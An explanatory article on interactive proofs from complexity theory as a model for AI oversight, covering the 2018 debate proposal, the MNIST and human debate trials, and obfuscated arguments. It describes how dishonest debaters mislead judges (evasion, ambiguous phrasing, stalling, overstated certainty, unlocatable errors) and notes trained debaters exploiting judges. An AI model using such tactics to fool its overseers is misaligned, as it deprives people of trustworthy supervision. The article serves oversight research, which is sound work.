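# Interactive proofs as a guide to AI oversight: what the analogy predicted and what experiments and training have shown

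## What interactive proofs guarantee

An interactive proof is an exchange of messages in which a powerful, untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. The idea comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced it in 1985, and László Babai did so independently the same year. Within a few years, theorists had proved that a verifier with limited computing power can check claims far harder than any it could settle alone. Since 2018, AI safety researchers have tried to use the idea to supervise AI systems, with an AI model as the prover and a person or weaker model as the verifier.

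Developers train AI models partly on human judgements of the models' work, which become more expensive as the work gets longer and requires more expertise. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the example of a model that drafts a long legal contract. Someone would have to read the whole contract carefully to produce a single training label. If that person could check a few well-chosen points and still reach a reliable verdict, supervision would cost far less. Interactive proofs offer this kind of saving in mathematics, under conditions that are hard to meet elsewhere.

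### Completeness and soundness

The verifier in an interactive proof follows a fixed procedure, may toss coins, and must finish in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the claim's length. The prover has no time limit. *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, a primer by Goldreich (2008), stresses that the verifier does not trust the prover, since a verifier who did would need no proof.

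The exchange must have two properties to count as a proof. Completeness means that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted. Soundness means that no prover, however clever, can get a false claim accepted except with small probability. In Goldreich's version of the definition, the verifier always accepts a true claim from the honest prover and rejects a false one at least half the time. The verifier can reduce the error rate by repeating the whole procedure with fresh coin tosses and rejecting if any run fails. After twenty runs, the probability of accepting a false claim is below one in a million.

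The coin tosses are essential because they keep the prover from predicting the verifier's questions. If the prover could predict every question, it could write out all its answers beforehand, and interaction would add no power over an ordinary written proof.

### How much a weak verifier can check

In complexity theory, the class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The class NP contains those where a "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if the certificate is hard to find. *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) illustrates NP with a prover called Pat and a verifier called Vanna. To convince Vanna that the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match, Pat shows her such a colouring and she checks each link. If no such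 colouring exists, Pat has no obvious short proof to show her.

PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation runs. A typical problem in PSPACE is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a game with a limited number of moves. A written proof that the player can win would need a reply to every move the opponent might make, at every turn, and would soon be too long to read. NEXP is larger still and contains problems whose certificates may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Theorists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP, and they have proved that NEXP is larger than both P and NP.

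Lund and colleagues recall that until the end of the 1980s, most theorists thought interactive proofs could verify little beyond NP. Their protocol overturned this view by giving Pat a way to convince Vanna that no three-colouring exists, and of many other claims. Shamir (1992), in *IP = PSPACE*, extended the technique to show that the claims a polynomial-time verifier can check by interactive proof (the class IP) are exactly those in PSPACE.

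The theorem does not limit how much computation the prover may use. According to MIT's *SumCheck* (2026), a set of lecture notes, the honest prover in Shamir's protocol may need exponentially more time than the original computation took. Later protocols, called doubly efficient, keep the honest prover's running time polynomial in that of the original computation, and the verifier's running time much smaller.

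### The sum-check protocol by hand

These results rest on a procedure called the sum-check protocol. For a small example, take the formula g(x,y) = xy + x. The prover claims that if x and y each range over 0 and 1, the four values of g add up to 3. The claim is true because g is 0 at (0,0), 0 at (0,1), 1 at (1,0) and 2 at (1,1). The verifier could add these four values directly, but with a hundred variables the sum would have 2¹⁰⁰ terms. The protocol would replace that sum with a hundred short rounds and a single evaluation of the formula.

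Both parties calculate modulo 11, keeping only the remainder after division by 11, so every number is a whole number from 0 to 10. Because g contains no power of x or y above the first, the verifier accepts only messages of the form "a number times the variable, plus a number". With an honest prover, the protocol runs as follows.

1. The prover adds up over y and leaves x open. Since g(x,0) + g(x,1) = x + 2x, it sends 3x. The verifier puts in 0 and 1, gets 0 + 3 = 3, and sees that this matches the claim. It then draws a random number, 5. At 5 the expression 3x equals 15, which is 4 modulo 11. The prover must now show that g(5,0) + g(5,1) is 4.
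2. The prover sends g(5,y), which is 5y + 5. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 and gets 5 + 10 = 15, again 4 modulo 11, as required. It draws another random number, 7. At 7 the expression equals 40, which is 7 modulo 11.
3. The verifier works out g(5,7) for itself: 35 + 5 = 40, or 7 modulo 11. The two numbers agree and it accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 4. It cannot send 3x, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. It has to send something else, say 4x, whose values add up to 4. But two different expressions of this form agree at one point at most, and 4x agrees with 3x only at 0. The prover therefore escapes in this round only if the verifier happens to draw 0, a chance of 1 in 11. (If it does draw 0, the prover can be truthful from then on and win.)

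When the verifier draws 5, the prover's expression gives 20, which is 9 modulo 11, but the true value is 4. The prover must now defend a new false claim, that g(5,0) + g(5,1) is 9. It can send 9y, which passes the verifier's addition check. The true expression is 5y + 5, which matches 9y only at y = 4, so the prover again has a 1 in 11 chance of avoiding detection. The verifier draws 7. The prover's expression gives 63, which is 8 modulo 11, but the verifier computes g(5,7), gets 7, and rejects.

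Both addition checks passed in that run, and only the last evaluation exposed the lie. MIT's notes make the same point with an example modulo 7 and give a general bound. The chance of accepting a false sum is at most the number of variables times the highest power of any one variable, divided by the number of available values. Here that is 2/11, about 18%. The best cheating strategy succeeds slightly less often, 21 times in 121, because the second chance arises only when the first has failed. Eleven values are far too few for serious use, but calculating modulo a 128-bit prime makes the chance of error negligible.

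The example also shows why the draws must be unpredictable. A prover who knew that the first number would be 5 could send 9x + 3. Its values at 0 and 1 are 3 and 12, which add up to 4 modulo 11, and at 5 it equals 4, as 3x does. The prover could then be honest in every later message, and the verifier would accept the false total.

The last step evaluates g at (5,7), which is not one of the four inputs in the original claim. The protocol depends on g having a value there too. To apply sum-check to a logical statement, theorists first turn it into arithmetic, as Babai, Fortnow and Lund explain in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*. They replace "and" with multiplication and "not x" with 1 − x, and they rewrite "or" in terms of "and" and "not". The resulting polynomial agrees with the logical statement wherever the inputs are 0 or 1. Its values at other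 points have no logical meaning, but the verifier uses them to detect a cheating prover.

### Written proofs, second provers and referees

In a probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP, the prover writes down the entire proof in advance and the verifier reads only a few bits of it, at random positions. Arora, Lund and colleagues proved in *Proof Verification and the Hardness of Approximation Problems* that every true claim in NP has such a proof, and that the number of bits the verifier reads stays constant however long the proof becomes. The verifier always accepts a correct proof of a true claim and rejects any supposed proof of a false one with probability at least one half. The proof has to be in a special, redundant format, because a spot check of an ordinary proof could easily miss one wrong line among thousands. The redundant format forces any supposed proof of a false claim to contain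 errors in many places.

A second prover helps in a different way, provided the two cannot communicate. A lone prover can tailor each answer to the questions it has already heard. In one construction that Babai and colleagues describe, the verifier puts all its questions to one prover, then puts one of them, chosen at random, to the other, who does not know the rest. If the first prover has been tailoring its answers, there is some chance that the two replies will differ, and enough repetitions make detection nearly certain. With two such provers, a polynomial-time verifier can check every claim in NEXP. NEXP is provably larger than P, so this verifier can check claims that no polynomial-time computation could settle unaided.

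The two provers may also be opponents. In the model that Kol and Raz (2014) study in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, one prover argues that a claim is true, the other argues that it is false, and the verifier acts as referee, exchanging private messages with each. One round of messages is enough for PSPACE, and a polynomial number of rounds are enough for EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time. Kol and Raz have in mind a customer who sends the same computation to two rival cloud services and can identify the right answer if at least one service is reliable. This guarantee depends heavily on the assumption that whichever prover is right also follows the protocol honestly.

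Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, combined the contest with the spot check. Two players, one for the claim and one against, take turns writing on a shared transcript, and the verifier reads only a constant number of bits of it. With the right format, this again covers all of PSPACE. They illustrate the result with a voter who has time for only a few sound bites of an election debate but can still tell, with near certainty, which candidate won. This is perhaps the classical model closest to AI debate, the 2018 proposal in which two AI models argue before a human judge.

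### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantees hold only if the verifier runs its checks exactly. Classical theory takes this for granted because its verifier is an algorithm. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that a person may misjudge even a fully specified check. In the example above, a verifier who got 8 instead of 7 in the last multiplication would have accepted the false sum. The bound of 2/11 covers only unlucky draws, not errors like this.

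Soundness must also hold against every prover, including provers that use strategies nobody has thought of. Establishing this requires a mathematical argument, such as the one about points of agreement for sum-check, because an experiment tests only the provers that the experimenters built, and a later prover may cheat more successfully. Some protocols, as Chen and colleagues explain, protect the verifier only against cheating provers limited to polynomial time. That weaker guarantee would often be enough for AI models, whose computing power is finite. Completeness is a much weaker requirement than soundness, since it needs only one prover who can make the honest case.

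The third condition is that the claim has a precise mathematical form. Sum-check requires a formula, and the classical theorems in general require a completely specified computation. "The four values add up to 3" meets this condition, but "This contract protects the tenant" does not, because its truth depends on a competent reader's judgement, which nobody can write out as a program.

### Oracles and relativisation

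Theorists typically represent something whose workings they cannot write down as an oracle, a black box that answers questions in one step. In work on AI oversight, the oracle usually stands for human judgement, though it can also stand for a database or the web. A computation may consult the oracle as it runs, and a good protocol should let the verifier reach a reliable verdict while consulting it far less often than the full computation would.

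A theorem relativises if it remains true when every party is given access to the same oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativise, and the evidence for this came before the theorem. In 1986 Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser constructed an oracle with which some claims of the "no solution exists" kind have no interactive proof, and they conjectured that the same was true without any oracle. Lund and colleagues disproved the conjecture by finding interactive proofs for all such claims in the oracle-free setting. Since the oracle construction remained valid, their method had to depend on something that an arbitrary oracle lacks.

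Fortnow argues in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* that arbitrary oracles lack the algebraic structure that the proof of IP = PSPACE needs. If g were a black box that answered only when x and y were 0 or 1, the verifier could not ask for its value at (5,7). Human judgement is a black box of this kind. In support, Fortnow shows that IP = PSPACE still holds when the oracle comes with an algebraic extension, a polynomial that matches the oracle on ordinary inputs and is also defined on others. The PCP theorem also fails with arbitrary oracles, but the equivalent theorem for debate holds, which partly explains why AI safety researchers tried two provers before they tried one.

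### Where the supervision of a language model comes from

A large language model uses the text so far to calculate a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and writes by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. Developers first fit the model to a very large body of text, then usually apply reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scorer grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is called the reward, and developers can obtain it in several ways.

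In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Training needs many more scores than people can supply, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices and use its predictions as the reward. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model compares or grades the answers instead, often using written principles. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answers automatically, by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or by running code against tests.

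The scorer here plays roughly the role of the verifier in an interactive proof, and the model plays the prover. But this setup lacks soundness. The algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, so if raters tend to prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the model will become more confident. Model judges also tend to favour answers because of their position or length, or because they wrote the answers themselves, according to research that Zhang and colleagues review. An automatic check is much less susceptible to such biases, but it exists only for tasks where a program can detect success, and faulty reasoning can still produce a correct final answer.

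Many of these errors can be corrected as long as the supervisor is more capable than the model. A teacher who can solve the problem will notice a wrong solution, however well written. Once the model is stronger, the supervisor can no longer produce the right answer for comparison and may be unable to follow the argument, so a correct answer and a merely persuasive one can look the same and both earn the reward. Hiring more raters helps little if they all miss the same errors. Yet training powerful systems to behave as intended depends on accurate human supervision of increasingly complex tasks, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) write in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. An interactive proof limits how often a prover can fool the verifier, however much more capable the prover is. A prover who falsely claims that the sum is 4 will succeed at most 21 times in 121,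 whatever its computing power.

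## The 2018 debate proposal and what it predicted

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed a way to supervise AI models on questions that people could neither answer nor check alone. Two models argue in front of a human judge, whose verdict supplies the reward for training. The paper drew on complexity theory to argue that a weak judge might be enough. The hope that training could produce strong debaters came from AlphaGo and its successors, which had mastered the board game Go by playing against themselves.

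Both debaters see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and chooses the debater who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

In the paper's example, two debaters argue about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and Alice resigns if she has no answer that would change the judge's mind. The debate follows a single line of argument and leaves out most of what a traveller might want to know. The debaters also cannot change their answers. If Alice switched to Hawaii, she would be conceding that Bali had beaten Alaska,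 so Bob should win.

As in RLHF, most of the rewards would come from a model trained to predict human verdicts. The debaters would train by playing against copies of themselves. After training, developers could skip the debate and use a debater's opening answer.

Irving said the idea came out of his work with Christiano on amplification, in which a person breaks a hard question into easier ones and a model learns from the recombined answers (Future of Life Institute podcast, *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*, 2019). Amplification fails if the person never thinks of the right sub-question. Someone screening job applications, for instance, may never ask whether an applicant's name influenced the decision, but an opponent in a debate has a reason to raise the point.

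The proposal rests on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues hoped that, if this is true, both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they could at equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone. They also hoped that self-play could then find such an equilibrium, and that the resulting models would be about as capable as models trained without safety measures, since developers would otherwise have little reason to use the method.

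### From prover and verifier to debater and judge

In the analogy with complexity theory, the debater takes the place of the prover and the judge takes the place of the verifier. For the theory, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time procedure that reads a statement and returns "true" or "false". They also assume optimal play, whereas trained models play however they have learned to. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later extended the analogy by treating a plan written in ordinary language as the counterpart of the computation in dispute. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) uses the words "prover" and "verifier" for the debater and the judge.

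Soundness works differently in the two settings, however. In the sum-check protocol, the verifier exposes a false claim through its own random draws, without the help of an opponent. The judge in a debate makes no random draws and relies on the opponent to find the flaw. A false answer therefore loses only if the opponent can find the mistake and the judge can recognise it once it is pointed out.

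### Why more rounds buy more power

Suppose a company wants a secure configuration for its computer network. If its engineers can write one, a model can learn by copying their work. If they can't but would recognise a good one, a model can propose configurations and learn from their approval.

The engineers often would not recognise a good configuration, because one may look sound and still have a hole in it. A second model can look for an attack. The engineers then have the easier task of deciding whether one particular attack succeeds against one particular configuration. If the attacker plays optimally and still fails, no attack works. In logical terms, there exists a solution that the judge accepts for every possible critique. A further round would let the defender answer the attack with a countermeasure, and so on.

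Each added statement moves the game up the polynomial hierarchy, a series of levels of complexity classes. Irving and colleagues paired each level with a kind of training.

| What the debaters contribute | What has to be true for a "yes" | Complexity class | Kind of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The judge's own answer is "yes" | P | Supervised learning |
| A solution | There is a solution that the judge accepts | NP | Reinforcement learning |
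| A solution and a critique | There is a solution such that for every critique the judge accepts | Σ₂P | Two-round games |
| A fixed number n of statements | The same alternation, n steps long | ΣₙP | n-round games |
| A number of statements that grows polynomially with the question | The same alternation, with no fixed limit | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

Directly judging a proposed answer can thus settle only problems in NP, while a polynomial-length debate can settle any problem in PSPACE. The two-sentence proof uses the textbook theorem that any PSPACE problem can be written as a formula with alternating quantifiers, and it needs none of the algebra behind IP = PSPACE.

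The judge needs to read only one exchange because optimal players would have chosen a better one if it existed. With ten possible statements at each of twenty turns, there are 10²⁰ possible debates. If any reply open to Bob led to a win, he would have chosen it, so his defeat in one debate is evidence about all the others. In the same way, an amateur can learn something about two Go professionals by watching a single game and counting the score.

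Irving and colleagues illustrate the method with a debate about how many primes are below some large number. In a small version of this debate, Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, although there are only six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must divide her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half he disputes.

1. Alice says that there are four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The judge checks that 4 + 3 = 7. Bob disputes the upper half, which contains two.
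2. Alice says that there is one prime from 9 to 12 and that there are two from 13 to 16. Bob disputes the range from 13 to 16, which contains one.
3. Alice says that there is one prime in 13–14 and one in 15–16. Bob disputes the latter pair.
4. Alice says that 15 is prime and 16 is not. Bob disputes 15. The judge divides it by 3, and Alice loses.

If a total is false, at least one of the two counts that add up to it must also be false, so Bob always has something to dispute. If Alice had given the correct total, six, every part of her count could have been true and Bob could not have won. For the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, the same game takes a hundred splits, and the judge still tests only one number. The sum-check protocol could handle such a count with a single prover, but someone would first have to turn the test for primality into a polynomial. The debate avoids this step because Bob can point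 to the wrong half, provided he can count the primes in any range well enough to know which half it is.

The same halving can settle a dispute about a long deterministic simulation by narrowing it to one step. If every step involves chance, Alice can choose the random outcomes so that each step looks plausible while the final result is extremely improbable. Irving and colleagues left this problem open. They described the comparison with complexity classes as an analogy, since they did not expect any practical model to solve all of PSPACE. They concluded from it that the judge's weakness need not limit what the models learn.

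### The MNIST experiment

The paper's one machine-learning experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judges were two small neural networks that saw only a few pixels of each image. Irving and colleagues trained one to name the digit from six randomly chosen non-black pixels and the other from four. They kept both judges fixed during the debates, because training them further would have required knowing the right answers.

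The two debaters saw the whole image. The honest debater had to argue for the correct digit and the liar for a wrong one. They declared their digits, then took turns revealing one non-black pixel each until the judge had its six or four pixels. The debater whose digit the judge scored higher won. Neither could misreport a pixel, but the liar could pick misleading ones. The liar tried all nine wrong digits for each image, and the image counted as a win for the honest debater only if all nine lies failed.

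| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Honest debater wins, lie declared in advance | Honest debater wins, lie left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |

OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, suggests that the gain arose because an image usually contains more pixels that support the truth than pixels that support any given lie. The lies that succeeded were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The rule about non-black pixels may explain this, since an honest debater could not point to an empty spot where an 8 would have ink.

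The gains of 29.5 and 37 percentage points come from games in which the judge compared only the two declared digits. The gains were smaller, at 15 and 11.5 points, when the liar did not have to declare a digit. In those games the judge chose among all ten digits, as it did when working alone, and the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit. They are the closer comparison with the unaided judge, but the games with declared digits are closer to the debate that Irving and colleagues had in mind. Declaring a digit also prevents the liar from changing its answer as the evidence comes out.

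The experiment showed that evidence chosen by two opponents can inform a weak judge better than evidence chosen at random. It could not test debate training, because the debaters did not learn. A search program picked each pixel after trying 10,000 continuations against the judge. The debaters were also given more information than the judge, as a substitute for the better reasoning a future AI system would have. This became a common test design, known as information asymmetry. Since every pixel was genuine, the judge never had to deal with a false statement.

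The 2018 proposal used informal games between people to test debates that allow false statements. Two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and could tell the judge anything, true or false, but each could reveal only one real pixel. Suppose Alice says that a spot is the cat's green eye, and Bob replies that it is a blade of grass. Alice points out that grass would continue above or below the spot, and the dispute narrows until one pixel can settle it. The honest player usually won. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, a follow-up from OpenAI, warns against concluding much from this, because people find it hard to invent consistent detail quickly and an AI model might not.

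*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) also describes informal debates between experts in theoretical computer science, with laypeople as judges. In one, even the layperson who was present throughout believed the liar. That judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert had not noticed. In a later debate about quantum computers, the judge could ask questions during the debate, and every judge identified the honest expert.

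### Five predictions

Irving and colleagues did not list their predictions, but five that experiments can test follow from the proposal.

1. Debate beats unaided judging: a judge who has followed a debate is right more often than the same judge alone.
2. Honest argument beats dishonest argument when both sides argue as well as they can.
3. More rounds help, because each reply lets the judge settle questions that were out of reach before.
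4. Stronger debaters make verdicts more accurate, because they come closer to the optimal play that the theory assumes.
5. Training to win makes answers truer, even though the reward depends only on the verdict.

The MNIST results support the predictions about unaided judging and honest argument in one narrow setting. They provide little evidence about the effect of adding rounds, because the games with more turns also gave the judge more pixels.

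*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* qualifies the prediction about stronger debaters. It describes debate as an amplifier whose effect depends on the judge. As debaters improve, a judge who can follow an argument and give up a mistaken belief will reach better verdicts, but a judge who welcomes any argument for an existing prejudice will reach worse ones, because skilled debaters will learn to supply such arguments. A threshold of ability may separate the two kinds of judge, and in 2019 nobody knew which side of it people were on. The essay also points out that experiments have to test whether the *winning* strategy is honest, because practised liars might still win even if honest debaters beat unpractised ones.

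The prediction about training is the most ambitious of the five, and for years it had no formal theory of its own. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) finds that small errors in the judge's feedback can do disproportionate harm to learning through debate, and that setting the debaters against each other is sometimes worse than having them cooperate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that debate training has raised accuracy on mathematics, but that debaters have also learned to exploit the judge.

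### What the authors doubted

The paper has a long section on reasons debate might fail, several of which concern the judge. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and a debate that follows only one line of argument may rest on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge rejects. Irving and colleagues suggested using several judges, selecting people who are good at judging, or training judges.

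They also doubted whether people could follow technical disputes. In one example, the debaters disagree about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is in a certain lemma. In principle, the debate can narrow to one inference that the judge can check by its form alone, without knowing what the words mean. The authors expected this to leave readers uneasy, since a debater might make a logical-looking statement with a hidden flaw. Some conclusions also rest on many weak pieces of evidence taken together, and a debate that focuses on a single point may work badly for these.

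Other doubts concern training. Self-play may not find optimal play, and play just short of optimal may not be honest. "AI safety via debate" describes a possible cycle in which both models learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a model that has started lying again. The paper also acknowledges that training a model to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. Rewarding both debaters for apparent honesty would be no safer, because they could then agree on the same lie. Arguing well might also take capacity that a model could otherwise use to find the answer, which would put debate at a disadvantage against less safe methods that need fewer resources.

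In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving also raised a problem with the model that predicts human verdicts. The plan assumes that judging is easier than debating. If the predictor needed human-level judgement before the debaters could learn anything, developers would have to align it first, and debate would only move the alignment problem from the debaters to the predictor.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a more recent paper from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists what is still missing: guarantees that training explores enough strategies, good human input, and a solution to obfuscated arguments. The 2018 paper had anticipated the concerns about training and human judgement. Obfuscated arguments are long arguments containing an error that neither debater can find. They came to light only in human trials in 2020, and they directly undermine the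 claim that lies are easier to refute than to tell.

### When does the truth win?

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) ask whether honesty wins in particular debates, rather than relying on the general hope that it does. They define the error of a debate as the distance between the winning answer and the truth, and call a debate "truth-promoting" if optimal play by both sides always brings the error to zero.

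To find out which debates are truth-promoting, they studied a simple model based on the MNIST game. The world is a list of features, and each debater can reveal N of them, one per move. The judge starts with correct probabilities and updates them correctly, except that it ignores that the debaters chose which features to reveal. If the answer depends on N features or fewer, the debate is truth-promoting, because either debater can reveal everything that matters. But the judge's error can be as large as possible if the answer depends on N + 1 features.

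Some of these failures occur because the question is unfair to one side. When a claim is true only if all of twenty conditions hold, its defender must demonstrate all twenty, while the opponent can talk about something else until time runs out. Other debates are unstable. If the question is whether the number of features present is odd, the last feature can reverse the answer, and a judge who expects no more surprises may switch from one confident belief to the opposite after every move. A dishonest debater can also stall by raising one unlikely problem after another, each of which the honest side must spend a turn explaining away.

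Debates do better when the arguments are independent and their weights add up, as with a list of pros and cons. Both sides then present their strongest arguments first, and an observer can tell early when the trailing side can no longer catch up. The verdict may still be wrong if the debate ends before all the arguments are made. If one side has three arguments of weight 3 and the other has twenty of weight 1, the first side leads by 9 to 3 after three turns each, although the full evidence favours the second by 20 to 9.

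In the 2018 game, a debater can make a general claim and the opponent can challenge it. The model leaves this out, although it is the source of most of the game's power. If the model allowed such claims, the defender of the twenty conditions could say that all of them hold and invite the opponent to name one that does not. The judge would settle the debate by checking that one condition. The question about odd and even numbers could be settled by halving, like the count of primes. Kovařík and Carey thought such claims were probably critical to the success of debate and left them for later work. The failures they found therefore apply to debates that consist only of presenting evidence. Debates that also allow general claims would need to be checked separately for the same weaknesses.

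"AI safety via debate" suggests swapping the order of the speakers as one check that doesn't require knowing the right answer. If the swap changes the result much, the debate is probably not a reliable guide to the truth. The MNIST results fit this rule. When the liar did not have to name a false answer in advance, moving first lowered the honest debater's win rate by 14 percentage points with six pixels and 17 with four. When the liar had to name one, the difference was about 3 points in both cases, and the verdicts were more accurate.

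## Obfuscated arguments, found in 2020 and answered on paper in 2025

The debaters in Kovařík and Carey's model could only reveal facts. In 2019 a team at OpenAI began staging debates in which people could say whatever they liked, and found that the honest side did not reliably win. Over the following year the team devised rules against most of the dishonest tactics it saw, but it had no rule against long arguments with an error that neither debater could locate.

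### The OpenAI trials

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) describe the first six months of their work. People played the parts of AI models, because a physicist whose pay depends on impressing a layperson has much the same incentive as a model trained on a layperson's ratings. The team reasoned that if no set of rules could make it worthwhile for the physicist to be honest, training a model with superhuman knowledge of physics would probably run into the same problem.

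Each debate had two debaters who understood the question and a judge who did not. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a wrong one by any means. The debaters were team members and paid contractors. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require more understanding than mathematics. One question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

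Finding suitable judges took some effort because workers recruited online tended to rush. The team eventually accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the judges could follow an argument but did not already know the answer.

In the first debates, the two sides exchanged short messages. These debates failed even when able, motivated judges spent about an hour on them and could question the debaters. The dishonest debater would ignore a question, pretend not to understand it or ask a new one, and the judge lost track of which objections still needed an answer. The team therefore changed the rules whenever it found a dishonest tactic that worked. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) lists the problems and remedies, and the main ones are below.

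| Dishonest tactic | Rule that the team added |
|---|---|
| Evading questions and steering away from weak points | Each side states a few claims and objects to the other's. The next round covers one disputed claim only, and the last round decides the debate. |
| Making true claims that mislead when taken together | A debater may also dispute whether the claims support the answer. |
| Using a vague phrase in two senses | Cross-examination |
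| Returning to the same question so that the debate never ends | A debater pays a small part of its score to choose the next claim. |
| Overstating certainty | The score depends on how accurate each side's probabilities are, instead of on who wins. |

The rule about certainty is needed because a win-or-lose verdict rewards exaggeration. If an honest estimate of a claim's probability is 98%, a debater who says 99.99% will look better 98 times in 100.

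Barnes and Christiano did not publish win rates. The trials therefore show which tactics can succeed against a careful judge, but not how often they succeed or how much each rule improved the verdicts.

### Cross-examination

Forcing the debate down to a single claim made ambiguity a much bigger problem, because a short claim out of context can mean several things. In one debate, the dishonest side argued that when the air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub. "The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice with its air bubble. The ice alone does displace more water once the air has gone, but that does not make the water spill. The dishonest debater could say that the phrase meant the ice alone if the honest debater questioned the increase in displacement, and that it meant the whole object if the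 honest debater questioned the spill.

Cross-examination lets a debater question a copy of the opponent, saved when the opponent made the statement. The copy has no information about which part of the argument was attacked later, so it cannot choose the more convenient meaning. If it answers that "the iceberg" means the ice alone, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it includes the air, the honest debater points out that the air escapes instead of sinking. The questioner may also ask several times and show the judge any two answers that conflict.

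The separated copies serve the same purpose as the second prover in the classical protocols, who catches a lone prover tailoring its answers. They also bring the same theoretical gain as a second prover. Barnes and colleagues showed that cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP if the debaters have unlimited computing power. However, they suspected that the game had no equilibrium, because a debater must act unpredictably towards one copy of itself while coordinating with others. They thought the lack of an equilibrium might make training unstable.

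People cannot be copied, so the trials needed substitutes for copies. If an answer surprised the questioner, the debaters could go back to the original statement, settle what it meant and replay the debate from there. Alternatively, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement could answer the question.

### An error that neither side can find

The remaining problem appeared when Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes was sure that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. Yet the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, which relates the pressure of a fluid to its speed, to argue that one jet went farther. Barnes knew this argument was wrong but could not say where the error was.

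Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with an argument of 100 steps, all of which must hold. Exactly one step is false, but neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob knows from another source that the conclusion is false, but the rules require him to point to the faulty step, so he has to guess. In 99 debates out of 100 he picks a true step, the judge finds nothing wrong with it, and Alice wins.

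Splitting the argument in half does not help Bob, because he has to guess which half contains the error. In the debate about primes, he could count the primes in each half and see which total was wrong. After about seven guesses, his chance of arriving at the faulty step is again around 1%. To have a 90% chance of finding it, he would need the judge to check 90 of the 100 steps, and a judge with time for that would have little need for a debate.

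A judge who distrusts every long argument, whether or not Bob finds a fault, gives up completeness, because true conclusions that need a long argument can no longer win. Suppose that Alice is honest and all 100 steps are true. A dishonest Bob can say that there is a mistake somewhere, that he cannot tell where, and that each step has about a 1% chance of being wrong. An honest Bob facing a flawed argument would say the same. If the judge checks one step, it will be correct every time when Alice is honest and 99 times in 100 when she is not. Trusting arguments that Bob cannot refute would keep completeness but give up soundness.

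Barnes and Christiano call arguments like Alice's obfuscated, and give a recipe for making them. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false. She then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Because F is false, exactly one of these assertions is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. Neither Alice nor Bob knows which. She can divide each assertion again with a new statement of the same kind, and every division leaves exactly one false assertion. After seven rounds there are 128 assertions, of which 127 are true.

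A cryptographic example shows how both debaters can know that an argument fails without being able to say where. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two large primes. A quick test proves that it is not prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. Alice claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it either. Bob would have to make progress on factoring the number to know which claim is false. Barnes and Christiano did not think this case would defeat debate in practice, because Bob could explain to the judge that factoring is much harder than checking a primality test, so his failure to find a factor means little.

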